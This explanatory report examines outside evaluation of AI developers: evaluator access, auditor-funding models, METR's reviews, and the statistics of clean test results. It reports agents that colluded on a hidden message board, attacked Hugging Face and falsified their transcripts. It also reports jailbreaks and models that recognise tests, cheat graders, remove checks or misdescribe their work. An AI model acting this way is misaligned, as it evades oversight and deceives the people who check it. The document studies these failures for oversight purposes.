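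Approved lists of interviewees limit what evaluators learn. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo Research may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

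This last rule is sensible because employees get things wrong, and a report shouldn't present a rumour as a finding. But if an engineer tells Apollo Research that her team switched off a monitor for a week, and the logs don't settle the matter, Apollo Research has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI then learns that somebody talked, and may quickly guess who from the short list of approved interviewees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That makes refusing somewhat embarrassing, but the engineer may still prefer to keep quiet.

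The right to report refusals partly makes up for the other restrictions. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then draw their own inferences if, for example, OpenAI refuses to hand over the results of a particular test. But evaluators can only ask for things they know exist, and the employees who could tell them may not be on the list.

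### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which gave its other employees a reason to be careful. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). People familiar with the matter said this included allegedly sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

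Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when, and that it put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

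Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied ever leaking any. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, in which they wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang alleged that the company had pushed out others before them in suspicious circumstances. The three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues.

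OpenAI replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders, who said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anybody for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. They also agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models. They did not describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private.

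Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the three and OpenAI each have an obvious interest in their own version. A company may have to dismiss people who pass on secrets, even to a well-intentioned organisation, and privacy is a legitimate reason for not publishing the details. But a company can easily call its reasons private when they are bad. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the episode to pull back from METR. It didn't obviously do so, since it named METR as one of its four evaluators in November.

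The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. An engineer who reads both accounts knows that OpenAI dismissed a man whose job was to talk to METR, apparently over how he talked to METR, but she doesn't know which rule he broke, so she can't be confident of avoiding the same mistake. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators. It could also let someone outside management, perhaps the Safety and Security Committee, read the investigation file and publish a verdict without the personal details.

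### "Employee-like access" in practice

Researchers outside OpenAI quickly compared the November agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's report, she gave the example of Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another and which none of the evaluators can read. An employee who had no Slack and could speak only to colleagues on a list would find it hard to do the job. Transluce likewise describes its own pilot as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

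A safety document describes the decision a team reached, but Slack messages from the week before may reveal that two engineers objected and that a manager wanted to ship by Friday. Evaluators with access to Slack would also learn which other documents to ask for. Slack contains plenty of irrelevant private material too, and OpenAI could reasonably want limits, such as access only to channels about the model under review.

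OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that it hopes to help establish best practice. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The first part of that answer is true only in the narrow sense that the industry has not agreed on a standard, as Anthropic also said in September. But by November OpenAI could have consulted AEF-1, the open letter and Anthropic's published terms with METR, and either adopted one of them or explained what it thought was wrong with them. The promise to deepen the relationships is more persuasive, because Transluce and OpenAI already plan a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027. According to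 Infobae, it will cover how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Apollo Research also regards its pilot as a first step towards wider rights.

### When the audited company pays

Many people distrust auditors paid by the company they audit. They argue that the auditor wants repeat business, while the client prefers a favourable report and can hire somebody else. Because readers of the report can't see how thoroughly the auditor looked, the auditor can please the client at little risk, and over time lenient firms will win more business than strict ones.

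An auditor's concern for its reputation does not always keep it independent. Defenders of private auditing argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client, since nobody pays for the signature of a firm with a record of approving false accounts. This was true of Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of hiding its debts, and Andersen collapsed with it. Keeping Enron's business was not worth that risk to the firm, but the partner in charge of the audit still had a reason to keep such a large client happy.

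Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work, but companies still paid for their own audits.

The record since then is mixed. In about 46 per cent of the audits the board inspected in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The inspectors often choose audits that look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion in its books probably didn't exist. Yet investors rely on audited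 accounts every day, usually without harm. The record suggests that people can trust an auditor paid by the client if someone else regularly checks the auditor's work.

AI evaluators have fewer protections than financial auditors. A listed company that dislikes its auditor has to find another, because audits are mandatory, but an AI developer that dislikes its evaluator can often let the arrangement lapse. Auditors also have detailed rules about what counts as a correct set of books, while evaluators still disagree about what counts as a safe model. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture are therefore more worrying than an ordinary audit fee. Anthropic argues that the work is too urgent to wait for a better system, which is a reasonable defence for a year or two but a weaker one after five years.

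The best evidence for changing how auditors are chosen and paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much pooled payment alone would have achieved.

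A similar pool for AI would take contributions from every frontier developer, and an independent body would assign the evaluators. Anthropic proposed pooled or public funding in its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The price wouldn't be prohibitive. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the higher assurance levels is consistent with $5 million per audit. At that price, annual audits of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index would cost $45 million a year.

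The other problems are harder to solve. Developers would lose control over who sees their secrets. A body that assigned evaluators at random might send a biologist to investigate a training run. If joining were voluntary, the most careless developers would stay out. If the contributors governed the pooled funds, they could still cut off funding to an evaluator they all disliked.

Governments could pay instead, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute. Public evaluators don't need a developer's fees, but their budgets depend on politicians, who may want a national champion to succeed or may buy its models for their own departments. Public supervision can also go wrong if companies can choose their supervisor. American banks and savings institutions paid fees to their federal supervisors and had some freedom to choose among them. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office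 of Thrift Supervision in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, and Congress later abolished that agency.

A supervisory body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would let developers keep hiring evaluators, while its inspectors re-examined some of the evaluators' work. It would need standards to inspect against, which accountants had for decades before the board existed. Inspections are expensive (the board cost close to $400 million in 2025), and auditors can cheat the inspectors. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after some of its senior staff used leaked information about which audits the board planned to inspect.

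In practice, donations are the main alternative to funding from AI companies. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's refusal of money from companies and executives doesn't fully address that concern, because it doesn't cover investors or ordinary employees. It does mean that Anthropic can't cut METR's budget after an unfavorable report.

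There are few hard figures on the size of the evaluation sector, but they suggest that developers could soon provide much of its money. If Anthropic and Accenture invest only the minimum they announced, they will together spend $400 million a year. By contrast, METR's $71 million may have to last several years. With sums like these, many of the jobs for young researchers who want to evaluate models will be at organisations that a developer funds.

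Even if their funding came from elsewhere, evaluators would still depend on developers for access. Transluce takes no fee, but it can't study OpenAI's internal tests without OpenAI's permission, and neither a donor nor a funding pool could change that without some power over OpenAI. Its six weeks will end around mid-January 2027, so it will be writing up its findings at about the time it and OpenAI settle the terms of the larger assessment.

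## What outside reviews have found

By December 2026, outsiders had finished only a few reviews that went beyond testing a model, and METR had contributed to most of them. METR's longest series of reviews covers Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In each one, Anthropic argued that a risk was low, and METR looked for flaws in the argument. This is narrower than estimating the risk independently, because the reviewer starts from the company's list of dangers and its evidence.

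### METR on Anthropic's risk reports

The series began with a 2025 pilot, for which METR read unredacted documents and interviewed Anthropic's staff. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own, was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

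A team inside Anthropic reviewed the same report. Anthropic says that both this team and METR endorsed its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and that it then substantially revised its threat models (its accounts of how a model could come to do serious harm). The two reviews may have reached similar conclusions because Anthropic's own reviewers are candid or because METR had little to add, and one pilot isn't enough to tell which.

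Anthropic's next sabotage report, dated 11 February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again read an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March. On 12 March, METR published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed.

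METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey showed very little, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent.

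METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 12 people, for example, that could turn "eleven people said no" into "everybody said no".

METR also objected to Anthropic's argument itself, which dealt with full automation. A model that can't replace researchers might still make them several times faster, and the argument missed the danger this could pose.

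METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but more evidence had emerged since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated this work in any of them. The tests are good evidence, but the lack of public reports is weaker because a company might not announce that a model had taken over some of its internal research. Anthropic was probably right, but it had not shown this when it first published the report, which was when the question mattered most, because neither piece of evidence was available to readers then.

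After seeing the edits Anthropic planned in response, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. But the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A better survey takes longer than correcting a miscount. By then Anthropic had released the next model, Opus 4.7, so the review could influence later reports but not the decision to release Opus 4.6.

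Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report, including an updated threshold for automated AI research and changes to how Risk Reports are reviewed. The list doesn't show that METR prompted either change. The report also includes Claude's own review of the chapter on misaligned models, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

In all these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk. There were good independent reasons to think that models of that period could not yet cause the catastrophes in question. METR's need to be invited back could also have encouraged it to agree, but it was willing to write that a client's evidence was inadequate. Nobody has yet seen a case where METR thought the risk was high and Anthropic thought it was low, so the reviews show that METR can find bad arguments, but not what either organisation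 would do if METR rejected Anthropic's conclusion.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risks from AI that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than it had had in earlier work of this kind. METR found, among other things, that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Two months after the report was published on 19 May, OpenAI's agents did both on a very large scale.

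### SecureBio's two roles

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested how well they could help with dangerous biology. It found that GPT-5.5 could help people troubleshoot virology experiments better than experts could, and it published its own report on the model.

SecureBio says that when it assesses a model, it asks for versions without safety filters. It keeps some test questions private so that it can compare the model's scores on those with its scores on questions that may have leaked. It gives developers only summary results, so that they can't train a model on the questions the model failed. Developers may ask SecureBio to redact confidential information, but not to hide an unfavourable finding.

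SecureBio is also conducting a pilot review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It assesses the company's written case, as METR did with sabotage, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable verdict is therefore hard to use as evidence, because readers can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published. They have that assurance for SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI could not have blocked merely because it was unfavourable. SecureBio's principles for model assessments suggest that it sees why this matters.

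### Six days at OpenAI

The most demanding outside investigation so far followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents were involved, and eight days later it agreed terms for the investigation with three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof.

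OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, and it also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

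The three researchers expected to spend two days on site. They began with about 80 transcripts, which are full records of an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 more during the visit, and a full copy of the agents' messages to each other arrived late on the last day. The researchers told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August.

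On that second visit, the researchers tested how complete their data was by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then collected a much larger set and invited the researchers back for two more days, bringing the total to six days and about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers estimated that this covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

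Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack. More than 90 per cent of the agents that had already been on the message board for some hours took part. The investigators also searched for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

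In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made small falsifications so that the record showed a different action from the one it took. The researchers did not learn until their third visit that these attempts had succeeded. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the public would not have learned one of its most important results, at least not from outsiders. The finding matters to anyone who relies on such records to check an AI system, because it shows that agents can alter them.

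### The investigators' account and OpenAI's

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The outside researchers had not seen or checked it. The two accounts agree on the outline and on why many of the agents attacked another company. These agents already had the string they needed, because it was easy to work out, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

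The accounts differ slightly on the motive. The outside researchers thought that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents trying to look up solutions. OpenAI's summary also gives several examples of agents that refused to join in or argued against a tactic. These examples are real, but a reader who saw only them might not realize that more than nine in ten of the established agents took part. The summary also leaves out the falsified transcripts, one of the outside researchers' main findings.

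The reports also give different figures for how many of the tasks could not be solved. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22 per cent, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's scoring didn't check the route, so a model could have "solved" an impossible task some other way.

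The more important differences concern matters the outsiders weren't allowed to investigate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May a team at the company saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what this meant. OpenAI also admits that it wasn't running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. It describes a second intrusion, into its own research systems, which lasted until 19 July, six days after the end of the period the outsiders could examine.

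OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these damaging facts, which nobody outside could have forced it to disclose at the time. But nobody outside the company has checked its reassurances. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that it used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors for a review of past activity. It's unclear from the summary whether the monitoring in the first claim also drew on those lessons. If it did, the claim is weak evidence of how well OpenAI would catch a new kind of misconduct.

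Outside researchers also couldn't verify OpenAI's explanation of the cause. The company thinks the agents learned to communicate without permission partly because it had trained other agents to work in teams, and that training had also rewarded some of them for probing the systems around them. According to The Decoder, METR believes that investigating such causes properly requires running the models involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, and searching the training data for similar incidents. The outside researchers got most of the transcripts and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they had no access to the training data and couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They could therefore describe the agents' behaviour but not establish its cause.

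OpenAI based its response mainly on its own inquiry. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has also set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a warning and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

### Letting AI agents read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for three people to read in six days or even six months. The researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and wrote well over 1,000 pages. Wijk and colleagues report that this sometimes went badly. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

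The agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacker disguised a malicious change as something harmless, and the agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack and made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out and weren't confident they would have noticed.

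After publication, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, quoted him and concluded that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". That judgement is fair about the interpretation but less so about the data, which ended up nearly complete.

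Some of these findings are more reliable than others. The figure of 1,200 agents depends largely on a plain text search for agents that had used the message board, so an AI's bad judgement is unlikely to have affected it much. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts. The 7 per cent figure is probably too low because the search missed some falsifications that the researchers already knew about. The account of the agents' motives is the least certain because AI agents chose most of the excerpts it relies on. A better model would help with all of this, but investigators of a future incident may again have to use a model closely related to the one they are investigating.

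The three researchers also disclosed that, while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators admit to this sort of pressure, though others have probably felt it. OpenAI did not pay the researchers. It could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the work, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. They said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

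### What government testers found before release

Government testers mostly work in the weeks before a model goes on sale, and the best evidence that they are useful is what developers changed afterwards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, although the product was already on sale. The UK AI Security Institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, which works for almost any request. These accounts come from the companies, which have no reason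 to publicise warnings they ignored.

The dispute over GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows where this arrangement falls short. The Institute judged the model to be the most capable in the world at individual cybersecurity tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to sell it to the public, relying on safeguards that refuse dangerous requests. The Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak of those safeguards in six hours.

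OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak they had verified. But the Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the piece, complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning suspicious users.

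His complaint is more about the order of events than about OpenAI's honesty. The Institute did the harder part by quickly finding a serious weakness, but the repaired version was never properly retested. A builder who fixes a leaking gas pipe normally has it tested again before the tenants move in. OpenAI was under no obligation to wait for a retest, and the Institute had no power to make it wait.

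Less is public about the American centre, whose work may also depend more on politics. Transformer relays a report that the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run it, then changed its mind during the hiring process. Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, was reportedly to take the job instead.

Government tests can also reveal misbehaviour by the models themselves. Wijk and colleagues cite a UK Institute incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards.

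### Has testing time grown?

Evaluators have long complained that they get too little time to test models before release. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it said it had done so in a relatively short time, with only simple software around the model, and that it expected the model to perform better with more effort from testers. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for safety tests that had once taken months.

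A year later, no outside tester had GPT-5.5 for longer than three weeks at a stretch. Companies don't publish testing times consistently enough to compare them properly, but there is no sign that testing time before release has grown much. The longer engagements of late 2026, such as Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI, are mostly not tied to a single release. They give evaluators more time to understand how a company works, but no say in when a model is released.

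An evaluator with three weeks and the right to return may well learn more than one with six weeks and no such right. The UK Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in about an afternoon but didn't get a second attempt. At OpenAI, the investigators didn't trust the draft from their first two days, and they got their results because the company let them return with better data.

### Who knew first

Some of the faults in these cases came to light only because of outsiders. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew it had miscounted its survey, or that OpenAI knew about the jailbreak the Institute found. It also took the outside researchers to show that the transcripts OpenAI had compiled covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The same summer, evaluators in the monitoring pilot found flaws that OpenAI then reported fixing. Hugging Face, also an outsider, disclosed the intrusion on 16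 July, and OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to it until 20 July.

In other cases the company found the fault itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran contractors' conversations with its models without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic disclosed this and used one of its models to search every message written by a person in that period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's staff or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Employees read the 62 that came from neither group, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of the contractors.

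Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during its cybersecurity tests. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, two of the three reportedly didn't know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. That admission may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic then asked METR to review the incidents.

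Outsiders have mostly found weak arguments and weak safeguards, which a careful reader or a determined attacker can find without seeing everything. Companies have mostly found faults in their own logs. This probably reflects who has the logs more than who is better at reading them, because the Hugging Face investigators found plenty once they had the transcripts. The public therefore still depends on companies to look for faults in their logs and disclose them. For instance, no outsider has publicly confirmed the reassuring result of Anthropic's search of the contractors' conversations, although an evaluator with access to the records could feasibly do so.

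The warning signs at OpenAI in late May don't fit either group. One team had seen an agent using a message board, but the people who later needed to know had not understood what it meant. An outside reviewer in June would only have needed to ask that team what it had seen and tell someone with the power to stop the tests.

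## How much a clean result proves

Suppose a reviewer had visited OpenAI in June 2026, interviewed every team except the one that had seen an agent using a message board, and reported no sign that agents were communicating without permission. Even if the reviewer had been honest and competent, the report would have misled anyone who relied on it. Deployers and regulators will often have to interpret reports that found no problem. How much these reports should reassure them depends on how hard the reviewers looked, where they looked, and whether their method could have revealed the problem.

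### What 300 clean trials show

Take a model that behaves well on all 300 tasks an evaluator gives it. (The numbers are an illustration, not a real test.) Perhaps it never misbehaves, or perhaps it misbehaves so rarely that 300 tasks weren't enough to show it. If it misbehaves on a fraction p of tasks, its chance of getting through n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask which failure rate would bring that chance down to 5 per cent, and treat the answer as the highest rate that the clean result leaves plausible. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper limit of

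p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n.

A clean result on 300 tasks puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 per cent, so it is compatible with anything from no failures to about 10,000 in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about 3 million graded trials with no failures.

A model that fails 1 per cent of the time will complete a test of 300 tasks without a failure about one time in 20. A company that tested 20 versions of such a model could expect one clean result, and might publish only that one.

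The formula holds only under conditions that real tests seldom meet in full. The trials have to be independent. If the evaluator ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the model did much the same thing on each repeat of a task, the test amounts to about 30 trials and the limit is nearly 10 per cent. The graders have to catch every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles. The evaluator also has to count every trial and keep the system unchanged throughout.

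The test tasks also have to be a fair sample of real use. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents and concluded that tests should match both the mix and the length of the tasks a model does in deployment. Even a perfect sample reflects only ordinary use, because attackers don't pick requests at random and can reuse one that works.

Evaluators who know roughly what they are looking for can do better than random sampling. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth examining. OpenAI has also built tests from past incidents, and reports that models which improved on those tests behaved more safely in use. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a third approach, adversarial auditing, in which AI agents with large computing budgets search for faults. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió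 que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in the way, and fabricated records without telling the user.

The 3/n formula doesn't apply to searches like these, because the evaluator chose where to look. A fault found this way shows what can happen, but not how often it happens to ordinary users. Learning both requires a targeted search to find faults and a random sample to estimate how often they occur.

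### When a model recognises the test

If the model recognises a fifth of the 300 tasks as tests and always behaves well on those, only the other 240 could have revealed a failure, so the limit rises only to about 1.2 per cent. If it recognises nine tasks in ten, the limit is nearly 10 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the test sets no limit on how often the model fails when it thinks a task is real, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often models recognise tests and whether they behave differently when they do.

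Recent models are good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and agents' work came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured scores of up to 0.83, and 0.95 for agents' work, on a different set of records.

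Small differences between these scores don't mean much. Models from every family tended to judge Claude's records more lifelike, so a model's score depends partly on whose records it sees, and the scores for the 12 models don't correct for this. The method also relies on models answering honestly, which nobody has tested. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice during an ordinary test, when nobody asks.

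The other common measure is how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a finding by Neo Research that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

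Counting these mentions gives only a lower limit on how often models notice a test, because a model can notice without writing it down. In Transluce's experiments on how models respond to different people, older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognised who was asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible". If a recent model's reasoning doesn't mention testing, that is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't notice the test than it would have been a year or two ago.

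It is harder to tell how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. An Indian team gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow, and told them either that somebody might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the share of answers that followed the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 percentage points for some models and 50 for others. The team worded the rules differently for each value it tested, so some of the variation may come from the wording. Telling a model about monitoring is also much more direct than letting it notice a test by itself.

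Anthropic's Fable 5.2 may have a more worrying version of the problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice put the model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

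Fable 5.2 also cheated less on peralice's wider set of such environments, about 10 per cent of the time against about 30 per cent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and overall it seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be at fault, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It tested the added line that had looked most telling in earlier experiments. If the results hold up, a deployer who compared the two models on environments like these would think Fable 5.2 much more honest than it is.

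Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found that a test can also make models look worse than they are. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and at similar moments in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. As Infobae reports, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

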